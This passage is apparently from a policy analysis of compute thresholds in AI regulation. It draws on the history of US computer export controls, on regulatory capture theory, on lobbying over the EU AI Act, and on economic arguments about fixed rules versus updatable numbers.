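A later law required GAO to assess each increase, but GAO's reviews came too late to inform the decision. The threshold of 190,000 MTOPS took effect in March 2002, and GAO reported on it in August. GAO's 2006 review appeared about two months after the new rule.

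### The case for 190,000 MTOPS

Manufacturers argued that ordinary business machines were reaching the threshold and that foreign companies would take the sales if American companies had to wait for licences. They also said that export profits paid for the research that kept American computers ahead, and that the US military increasingly relied on those computers.

GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony from September 1998, reported that American manufacturers had not identified any sales in tier 3 lost to foreign competition. Foreign suppliers did not appear to offer computers above 2,000 MTOPS there without restrictions. When the administration raised the thresholds in 1999, it said the machines had become too widely available to control. GAO could not assess this claim because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

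The increase to 190,000 shows most clearly how the government chose a number. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American manufacturers and trade associations, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher threshold. Industry representatives told defense officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. In December the president's report to Congress repeated the prediction and named ten companies.

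GAO contacted all ten companies on the list. By May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Its director of government affairs was co-chairman of the coalition that had asked for the change. None of the five foreign companies made one, although foreign supply was the first thing the report had to address. Several companies said there was no software or market for such powerful machines.

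The Commerce Department did not check the prediction with a formal study of foreign suppliers. Its officials told GAO this was because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources.

The president's report was weaker still on the other two requirements. It gave little information about which military programs could run on computers between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS. It said that fast computers would be of little value to countries inexperienced in using them, but did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. Defense officials told GAO that the level was based on the market and the government's view of what it could control, not on military applications. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

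The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough, that the industry's letter was not the only reason for it, and that the market had developed more slowly than expected. The State Department gave a better answer. It accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that the government could no longer control fast computers effectively, because foreign buyers could link slower ones together. If that was true, a careful study of military uses would not have changed much.

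People who wanted tighter controls could cite real cases. Russia had obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre by evading the licence requirements, and agreed to move them only after two years of negotiations. A Chinese military research institute had acquired a Sun Microsystems machine through a Hong Kong distributor, reportedly without a licence. It was difficult to check how computers were used once they were in China. By early 2002 the Commerce Department had more than 700 overdue inspections there, though an official said that some were for machines too old to need controlling.

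The commercial stakes were also smaller than the lobbying suggested. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that China bought about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled about $35 million that fiscal year. These figures exclude sales that companies hoped to make there later, and industry representatives had described China as the market that mattered in the long term.

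### Clusters and a new unit

The State Department was referring to clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers linked by software and network equipment to work as one system. A buyer who needed a licence for a 100,000-MTOPS machine could instead buy many small computers without a licence and connect them. GAO itself had said in December 2000 that this made controls on individual machines ineffective.

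Officials disagreed about how well clusters could substitute for the controlled machines. The State Department thought clusters could do nearly everything those machines could. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of single machines from American suppliers, but officials within the department were divided. Clusters were also harder to run, especially without a manufacturer's software. GAO argued that a higher threshold let foreign governments avoid this difficulty by buying the faster machine.

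The formula treated systems built from cheap, widely sold processors as equivalent to expensive vector computers, which the government considered more valuable for national security. Vector computers perform the same operation on long lists of numbers at once. The formula also counted short calculations of the kind used in video and sound, which could overstate an ordinary computer's scientific performance by up to a factor of two.

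Researchers at Stanford told the Commerce and Defense departments in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. In December 2000, GAO recommended abandoning it. The next month President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls altogether, but that the 1998 act obliged him to keep them. Two expert groups also called for dropping MTOPS, in February and April 2001. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions of the 1998 act that required the controls.

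In February 2006 the Bush administration finally replaced the formula. The new one, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the precision that scientific work needs, and multiplies the computer's peak speed by a weight:

adjusted peak performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × 0.9 for vector processors, or × 0.3 for others

The result is in weighted teraflops, and the new threshold was 0.75. An ordinary cluster with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second is weighted by 0.3, so it scores 0.6 and needs no licence, while a vector computer with half that speed scores 0.9 and needs one. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the 0.3 weighting a rough approximation of how the two types compare across a range of programs.

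The Commerce Department had said in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. But Congress never rewrote the provision, and the president replaced the measure by sending the same kind of report he would have sent to raise the number. Presidents had raised the number seven times since 1993, but officials took more than ten years after the Stanford study to replace a measure they knew was flawed.

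The new formula also raised the threshold considerably. GAO's June 2006 review found that 28 of the 29 computers licensed for tier 3 since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence. It also found that the president had again failed to meet the three requirements, and that officials could not document how they arrived at 0.75. The Defense Department answered that mass-produced machines would soon pass the old threshold, and that listing every military use was impractical because there were too many uses and computing changed too fast. The administration had not told Congress this or asked it to change the requirement.

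### What the threshold followed

The threshold rose with the speed of the computers that companies wanted to sell, and by 2002 it exceeded that speed. But the increases did not reflect the military risk, because a computer fast enough to help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002, even if it was by then an ordinary office server.

Stanford's researchers had estimated the computer performance needed for various military tasks, and McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce their list. Simulating nuclear blasts took roughly 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, so the August 2000 threshold was already above the whole range. Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons took 46,000 to 76,000, and the threshold passed that range in January 2001. The most demanding task, processing signals from a submarine-hunting sonar, took at least 120,000. After January 2002, no task on the list had a minimum above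 the threshold.

Weapons designers use the fastest machine they have, so these figures don't show the minimum they need. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS computer, which would not have needed a licence even under the 1996 rules. Similarly, the State Department said that most nuclear weapons calculations could run on uncontrolled machines and would only take somewhat longer. No single number could have separated safe computers from dangerous ones. GAO complained that nobody had properly assessed the harm, but it did not claim to have found any.

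Presidents repeatedly raised the threshold that manufacturers cared about while others stayed low for years, which suggests that commercial pressure mattered. A separate anti-terrorism control in the same regulations still started at 6 MTOPS in 2006, about the speed of an Intel 386. American companies had little prospect of selling computers to the countries it targeted, though the government may well have wanted to keep the figure low. Officials also overlooked a 500-MTOPS figure in a procedural rule for years while they raised the main control level several times.

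Raising the threshold was still better than never changing it. If it had stayed at 2,000 MTOPS, officials would have had to review sales of desktop computers within ten days and then visit the buyers, though they were already hundreds of visits behind in China. A licence also does little good if the buyer can easily get the same computing power without one, so foreign supply and clusters were legitimate reasons to raise the threshold. But those reasons should have been weighed against the military uses, as the 1998 act required, and an incomplete report still started the 60-day clock.

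The European Commission could repeat this mistake if it raised the 10^25 threshold only because training runs had grown. The equivalent of the missing analysis would cover what models between the old and new thresholds can do and whether anyone would still examine them. Thompson's proposal would have given the legislature such an analysis in time to act on it.

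## Can whoever updates the number be captured?

American presidents repeatedly raised the export threshold for computers at the request of the companies that sold them, and at least once they relied on those companies' predictions. This looks like regulatory capture, in which companies steer a regulator towards their own interests and away from the purpose of the law. But the companies' case for raising the threshold was partly right, because foreign buyers could link cheap machines together. If the European Commission raises its 10^25 threshold and AI companies welcome the change, we can't tell from their reaction whether they captured the Commission.

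### Stigler's trucks and a stricter test

The modern theory of capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Mancur Olson the idea that a small group of producers organises more easily than a large, scattered public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

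One of Stigler's main examples is the legal weight limit for trucks. Every American state had one by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found higher limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because the average rail haul was longer. For four-wheel trucks, each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Together, the three factors explained half of the variation between states.

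Lobbying by railroads would produce this pattern, but it is only a correlation. Stigler thought he could infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it, and an otherwise appreciative essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. They say anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest specifically enough that somebody could prove them wrong. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited isn't enough.

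Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it grew older. The letter shows only that one well-placed man expected capture, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture itself.

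Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. When it is weak, companies make a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. When it is strong, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. Stigler worried mainly about rules that shut out competitors, but companies can also get rules loosened or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. If AI companies got the Commission to set its compute threshold too high, that would be corrosive capture, but probably weak, since the largest models would still be above the threshold.

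### Would a rise to 10^26 be capture?

Suppose the Commission raises the EU threshold to 10^26 in 2027. The first part of the test is already difficult. People who disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall also disagree about what the extra duties are for, so a critic has to choose one purpose and defend it.

Even then, companies' approval of 10^26 would be weak evidence that it departs from the public interest, since the outside experts who advised the Commission recommended the same figure. A threshold of 10^27 would be easier to attack because it would be above every training run whose size outsiders know.

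The third part of the test requires evidence that industry caused the change. For example, figures from a company's letter might reappear in the Commission's reasons, or a draft might change after private meetings without any new data. Auditors found something close to this in the export case, where the president's report to Congress repeated the computer industry's prediction. But they did not show that the higher threshold did harm, so the case meets the third part more clearly than the second.

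### Why companies could influence the number

Few companies train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and each would save a lot of money on evaluations, security and reporting if the threshold rose above the compute used for its models. The risk from an unexamined model is spread over hundreds of millions of people, most of whom don't know what a FLOP is. By Stigler's reasoning, we should expect the companies to get the threshold raised.

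However, the biggest companies' largest models would probably be above 10^26 too, so raising the threshold would mainly help companies just over the old line, such as Mistral. A leading company might prefer a low threshold that puts the same duties on its smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, questions whether this is common, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts pressure from many other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including schools, lawyers and media companies. These groups might well want stricter rules on AI, but a newspaper, for example, has little reason to care whether a threshold is 10^25 or 10^26.

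Companies also have information that the Commission needs. A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model, which outsiders often have to guess from the model's test scores. It also knows how large its next training run will be and how much capability it can get from a run just under the threshold. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance usually turn to experts who work for the dominant companies.

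The Commission can now compel some disclosure. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documentation and run its own evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers to questions it had sent in late August. The questions were about safety and security measures, not the threshold, but the power to demand documents makes the AI Office less dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

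It still needs people to read them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office as a whole employed more than 125, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). By October, critics were questioning the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

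An understaffed office has its own reason to want a higher threshold, because every model above the threshold adds work. The Commission's outside experts cited the staff shortage as one argument for setting it at 10^26. If the Commission raised the threshold for that reason, companies would get a lighter burden without having lobbied for it. This wouldn't be capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, unless the companies had also worked to keep the office small.

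Staff also move between regulators and companies. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy one, and an official who used to work for one may still see the question as the company does. The Commission can't easily avoid this by hiring other people, because few people understand large training runs and companies can pay them well.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

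The most direct study of these channels is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were American, but three interviews were with people at European organisations and one was with a British expert. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

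In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping what officials see as the problem and which solutions they consider. Ordinary advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Influence through academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, came up in ten, and control over information in nine. Only one person mentioned flooding officials with material. These counts reflect what the experts noticed, possibly prompted in part by the table, rather than how often each method works.

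Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors. One of the three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost billions of dollars.

A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than their opponents. Arguments about a compute threshold are almost entirely technical. Most campaign groups and nearly all legislators have little to say about whether synthetic data or distillation should count towards 10^25, although the answer determines which companies have duties.

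The interviewees disagreed about how much the movement of staff matters. Some thought it was not yet a serious problem, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. Wei and colleagues mention a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. That is good evidence of access, but nobody has shown that this access changed a law.

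More pessimistically, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) consider the influence of AI companies a threat to the rule of law in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in press coverage of large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document many attempts at influence, but they are a poor guide to which ones succeeded.

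### Lobbying over the European threshold

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies lobbied about that, and so did the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that employs Uuk, which asked for such rules in a consultation that August. The French government advanced a proposal to treat these models separately when it chaired the Council in 2022, and in June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position with dedicated, tiered duties for them.

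In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding duties on the models themselves. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, while developers followed codes of conduct that initially carried no penalties. They argued that heavy rules on the underlying technology would hold back European companies.

Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, was one of those companies. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the Act's requirements. An interviewee at a European think tank also described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced.

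So there is evidence that companies tried to move the number, and that the French government became more hostile to the rules after a French company emerged that would have to follow them. This may suggest capture, but the government had its own reasons to want a national AI champion, and its negotiating position did not determine the final law. The agreement reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for the most powerful models and set the threshold at 10^25. The three governments got a voluntary code of practice, but only as a way for companies to show that they were meeting their legal duties. Epoch AI estimates that two models Mistral released in 2024 were above the threshold, so if the company hoped to stay below it, it did not do so for long.

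Figures on lobbying meetings are even weaker evidence about the threshold, because they show who attended but not what attendees said about compute or whether anyone acted on it. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior Commission members registered in 2023. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports a count for 2025 by two campaign groups, in which 69 percent of Commission meetings were with business and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. A campaigner also told Soares about a consultation on AI policy where only one of the 11 or 12 participants came from civil society.

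The publicly known requests for a new EU threshold in 2025 and 2026 came from governments and experts, as Bertuzzi reported. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help local companies, and no government is known to have asked for a lower one. It is not publicly known whether companies prompted the governments. Either way, the EU had not raised the threshold by late November.

European businesses gained more in 2026 from changes to the part of the Act that only legislators can amend. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The campaign groups that counted the meetings say the amendments came from corporate lobbyists' wish-lists. Others defended the delay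 as giving companies and regulators more time to prepare. Either way, legislators moved the original deadline even though it was fixed in a statute.

### Lobbying over the American state laws

California's legislators took the 10^26 threshold from Joe Biden's executive order, so state-level lobbyists did not choose it. But Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, added a $100 million cost test to the bill after start-ups and investors had campaigned against it, saying it would burden small developers. The European record does not show a similar sequence of pressure followed by a change. Still, the cost test also had a decent public reason, since falling prices would otherwise have brought ever smaller companies over the compute threshold.

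Companies seem to have cared more about whether state laws should exist at all. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a forum post, judges that every leading American AI company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic wanted federal law to override state law. This is one observer's assessment, and it doesn't cover the compute figures. But a federal override could make the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York irrelevant without anyone amending them. Carpenter and Moss describe a precedent from the 1990s and early 2000s, when federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the national banks and savings institutions they supervised.

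### Does a fixed number escape capture?

Fixing a number leaves companies no official to persuade afterwards, but they can still influence the people who set it. The truck limits Stigler studied were in state law, and at least one participant believed that the weapons laboratories had helped push the 1974 test limit upwards. Carpenter and Moss note that once a statute favours an industry, it is exceedingly difficult for anyone else to steer the statute's administration back towards the public interest. A regulator under different leadership can correct a bad amendable threshold much faster.

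There is still a case for leaving the decision to legislators. Carpenter and Moss think that loosening a rule through an elected legislature is less likely to be capture than doing so inside an agency, because voters can approve or punish what legislators do. This argument is stronger for a large, visible change than for a change to one exponent in a long bill.

An industry can also benefit when nobody revises a number. Carpenter and Moss discuss the US limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large companies had stopped asking for changes to the limit once they complied, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss think he was too quick to conclude that this was capture. A rule may also last because of inertia, broad public support, or American political institutions that make any change difficult. The same caution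 applies to the 150-kiloton limit and to every compute threshold that has not changed.

Who gains from an unrevised compute threshold depends on how high it is. California's threshold of 10^26 increasingly benefits developers who can match the best models with less compute, because their models become more capable every year without being covered by the law. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 may benefit the leading companies, which can comply more easily than the smaller rivals now reaching it.

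Blocking a revision also takes less effort than winning one. In Sacramento, opponents need to stop a bill at only one stage, while in Brussels it may be enough to persuade the Commission to study the question for another year. Neither leaves much evidence, because there is no draft to compare with a lobbyist's letter. Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent may lead people to miss some real cases of capture, and captured decisions to do nothing are probably missed most often.

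### Checks on the Commission

Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold during the objection period, which makes a blatant favour to industry risky. But an objection cannot make the Commission act, so it doesn't help if companies have persuaded the Commission not to change the threshold.

The scientific panel gives the Commission a source of expertise outside the companies. According to Uuk, its 60 members come largely from universities, public research and civil society, are barred from having ties to AI providers, and advise on how to classify models. Uuk also reports that members of the wider Advisory Forum chose one co-chair from a campaign organisation and one from an AI company in November 2026. Neither body can set the threshold. The ban on ties covers only the panel's members, and the interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that company money and computing power influence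 academic research more widely. Still, if the panel recommended one number and the Commission adopted another that companies had asked for, outsiders would have something definite to investigate.

The Commission must also state its reasons when it adopts a delegated act, so anyone can compare those reasons with what companies requested. But presidents also had to justify each new export threshold to Congress, and when they sent incomplete reports, they didn't have to withdraw the increase. The Commission has left the threshold at 10^25 since 2024, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons for doing so.

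Courts are likely to protect companies better than they protect the public. If the Commission lowered the threshold, a developer that gained new duties could probably sue, as Dyson did over energy labels. A campaign group or a city would probably lack the right to sue if the Commission raised it, as Paris, Brussels and Madrid did over diesel emissions. A member state or the Parliament could still sue, but some of the governments most interested in the threshold have asked for a higher one. A cautious Commission lawyer would therefore worry more about lowering the threshold than about raising it, even if no company had threatened to sue.

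## When is a fixed number worth keeping although it grows less accurate?

A fixed number that slowly goes out of date may still do less harm than one a regulator can change, if lobbying or overwork leads the regulator to choose the wrong number. How long that remains true depends on how fast the right value changes, how far off the regulator tends to be, and how much people gain from a number that nobody can easily change. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in central banking. Research on treaties offers less support for permanence.

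### Why a well-meaning government might tie its own hands

A government can do worse by always picking the best policy available at the time than by following a fixed rule, even if it understands the economy and wants what the public wants. Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this happens because people act on what they expect the government to do later.

Suppose a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would protect any houses that were already there. It announces that it will build no dams. People expect it to change its mind once their houses are standing, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building there would have avoided the cost of both the houses and the dams. This problem is called time inconsistency. The rule that is best to announce today is tempting to abandon later, so nobody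 believes it.

Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon see fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that investors in the 1970s were avoiding new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

Their main example was inflation. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2003), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, give a version simple enough to work through. Workers settle their wages in advance according to the inflation they expect, and then:

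unemployment = natural rate + expected inflation − actual inflation

Suppose the central bank dislikes unemployment and inflation equally, and minds each extra point more than the last. Suppose also that the natural rate of unemployment is 5 percent. If workers expect no inflation, the bank can reduce unemployment by surprising them with some. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, and expected inflation rises until it reaches 5 percent, where the bank no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is then still 5 percent. A bank with no power to inflate would have had the same unemployment but stable prices.

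Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers don't have to be stupid or evil for this to happen. They recommended rules simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and a slow procedure for changing those rules except in emergencies. For example, they mentioned that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years.

### Does anyone act on the threshold they expect in two years?

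According to Kydland and Prescott, a government can safely set policy afresh each time if later policy has no effect on what people do now, or if what they do now makes no difference to the outcome. So the argument for a fixed compute threshold holds only if developers behave differently in 2026 because of the threshold they expect in 2028.

A fixed number is probably worth keeping in some cases, even as it grows less accurate. A start-up that designs a model to finish just under 10^25 operations would lose part of its investment if the Commission then lowered the threshold. If it fears this, it may not train the model at all, like the investors who stayed away from oil.

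As in the flood plain example, companies may put off hiring the staff and building the security that the extra duties require, because they expect the Commission to raise the threshold rather than burden dozens of unprepared firms. If enough of them wait, the Commission will face that situation. Companies that had put off preparing for the EU's duties on high-risk AI turned out to have guessed right when the EU postponed those duties in July 2026.

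These effects seem modest for the largest developers, because complying with the extra duties costs little compared with a big training run. Weapons designers had more at stake, since a lower test limit could rule out a whole warhead programme.

Advance notice gives companies much of what they need for planning, and a regulator can provide it without fixing the number permanently. The EU's objection period already gives some notice. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be awkward here. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold before a new number took effect, so the regulator would have to base that number on a forecast.

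### Lines that everyone already knows

Time inconsistency is a reason to make a number hard to change, but it doesn't explain why people settle on a particular number. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to agree on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Economists call such an answer a focal point: each person picks it because they expect the other to pick it. Schelling's sample was small and informal, and came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central. That shared route supports his point, since what people expect of each other depends on what they have in common.

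The 150-kiloton limit works similarly. The number was fairly arbitrary, but once both governments had accepted it, a proposal to move to 130 would have raised the question of why not 100. By this logic, zero is the best focal point, because a complete ban leaves no quantity to argue about. That may help explain why limits of 1 or 10 kilotons attracted few committed supporters.

In AI law, the clearest focal point is 10^26, which California, New York and South Korea all use. A company can plan around one number more easily than three, although nobody has shown that 10^26 is right for all three places. If California alone moved to 3 × 10^25, it might get a better threshold but make planning harder for companies.

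However, a focal point is useful only where people have to match each other's choices. A developer can look up the European Commission's threshold, so it doesn't have to guess the number. Focal points are therefore a good reason for regulators to use the same number, and for two rival governments to keep a number they have agreed on, but a weak reason for one regulator not to change its own threshold.

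### Treaties with an end date

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical one has a finite duration. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones set an end date. This is surprising if governments make promises credible by limiting their own future choices.

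Koremenos's explanation is that changing circumstances alter who gains from an agreement. A government will be tempted to break a deal that has turned against it, and a government that foresees this may never sign. If the deal lasts five years, everyone may find it worthwhile to keep it until the end and then renegotiate. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019), she argues that a finite term can make a commitment credible.

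Koremenos's best example is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing fast, wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would expire. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the 1962 and 1983 agreements. She thinks the United States would probably not have joined a permanent agreement, since it disliked cartels and wanted this one mainly to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War.

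Koremenos tests the general claim on 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One set of coders judged the problems each agreement had to solve, and a separate set recorded its provisions, so that neither task would influence the other. The coders classed 60 percent of the agreements as highly uncertain, meaning that later events could greatly change who benefited or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work. According to *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), governments use finite terms more when uncertainty is high and when they are more risk-averse, and less when such terms are burdensome.

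Another drawback of permanence is slower negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short term. Governments presumably bargain harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely, but some subjects may both suit permanent rules and take longer to negotiate.

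This evidence shows more clearly what governments choose than whether the choice works. A government may prefer a five-year term because it makes cooperation last, or because it makes leaving less embarrassing. But Koremenos makes a good case against treating permanence as a sign of seriousness. She notes that the United States has joined human rights treaties that have no end date but are so vague that they require little of it.

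By her reasoning, a compute threshold should have an end date, because estimates of efficiency gains range from 2x to 60x a year. The AI Act wrongly sets a five-year term for the Commission's power to change the threshold but no end date for the threshold itself.

The default also matters. The test treaty renews automatically, so inaction keeps the limit, whereas coffee quotas lapsed unless governments agreed on new ones.

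An earlier paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001), adds that renegotiation is useful if the parties learn from experience how the agreement is working, and less useful if unrelated events hide its effects. Her case study is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. By 1995 its members had seen enough to extend it indefinitely. Learning from experience is harder for AI regulators. A regulator who sees no disaster after three years of a compute threshold has learned much less, because the threshold may have selected the right models for inspection, or the models may have been harmless anyway.

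### A limit with freedom below it

A legislature can let a regulator change the number freely in one direction and restrict changes only in the direction the regulator would be tempted to move it.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe reached this answer by giving the central bank some information that the public lacks. Each year the bank alone knows how much inflation the economy can tolerate. A rigid rule wastes that knowledge, but a free bank is tempted to claim every year that conditions are special. In their simple example, a permanent commitment to zero inflation beats complete freedom when

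variance of the bank's private information < 2 × (natural unemployment rate)²

With a natural unemployment rate of 5 percent, the fixed rule does better unless the standard deviation of the tolerable inflation rate is more than about 7 percentage points. The natural rate matters because higher unemployment gives the bank a stronger reason to inflate.

They show that, in a broad class of cases, it is better than either to legislate a maximum inflation rate and let the bank choose freely below it. The stronger the temptation, the lower the maximum should be. In the published version, Athey and colleagues (2005) conclude that the bank should have no freedom if the temptation is severe and the bank's private information is unimportant.

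Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, find the same pattern in a person who wants to save for retirement but is always tempted to spend. Banning all choice would prevent overspending but leave the person unable to pay for an emergency. Under certain conditions on how such needs vary, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, with freedom to choose any amount above it. Governments tempted to overspend can use a spending limit in the same way.

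Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the original paper's propositions and showed that the best rule sometimes involves deliberate waste. For example, it may let people with the most urgent needs spend more only if they also throw some money away. Both models also assume that each period's needs are independent of the last, which describes training compute poorly because this year's change carries over into the next. Halac and Yared (2014) study a government whose needs do persist, and find that the best rule then depends on what has happened before.

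For the AI Act, the equivalent would be a maximum value for the threshold. If legislators feared that companies would get the threshold raised too far, they could let the Commission choose any value up to 10^26. If they feared that an anxious regulator would try to cover every model, they would need a minimum. So they need to know whether the regulator is more likely to set the threshold too high or too low. The Commission's shortage of staff and the threat of lawsuits from companies both make too high more likely, so a maximum makes more sense. But a maximum is also a fixed number, and it would go out of date.

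### How long can a fixed figure stay ahead?

The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs. It measures error in powers of ten, so a threshold ten times too high and one ten times too low are both off by 1. It then squares the error, so large errors count much more than small ones.

A fixed figure starts out correct, and the right value moves away from it by d each year. After t years the error is d × t, and the average squared error over the first T years is

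d² × T² / 3

A regulator that keeps updating the number, but always lands b away from the right value, has a squared error of b². The fixed figure has the smaller average error as long as

T < √3 × b / d

Suppose the regulator is always off by a factor of ten, so b is 1. If the right value depends on efficiency gains of 3x a year, d is the base-10 logarithm of 3, or about 0.48, and the fixed figure does better for about 3.6 years. At 6x a year, it does better for about 2.2 years. The direction of the drift makes no difference, so if the right value instead follows the largest training runs, which grow about fivefold a year, the fixed figure does better for 2.5 years. For a unit whose meaning stays constant, such as the kiloton, d is 0, and a fixed figure that was right at the start always does better.

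These periods make the fixed figure look slightly better than it is, because they include its accurate early years. At 3x a year, its error exceeds the regulator's after 2.1 years, but its average error stays lower until 3.6 years.

The answer also depends heavily on b, which nobody has measured. If the regulator is off by a factor of three instead of ten, the fixed figure loses its advantage after 1.7 years. The EU's negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. If that figure was right then and efficiency has improved 3x a year, it became less accurate than a regulator off by a factor of three in 2025 and will become less accurate than one off by a factor of ten in 2027.

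People may also value a number for being fixed, however accurate it is. Call this value c and measure it in the same squared units, so that c = 1 means certainty is worth as much as avoiding a constant tenfold error. The fixed figure is then preferable as long as

T < √(3 × (b² + c)) / d

The table keeps b at 1 and shows how many years the fixed figure stays ahead.

| Efficiency gain per year | No value for credibility | c = 1 | c = 3 |
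|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | Always | Always |
| 2x | 5.8 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| 3x | 3.6 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| 6x | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
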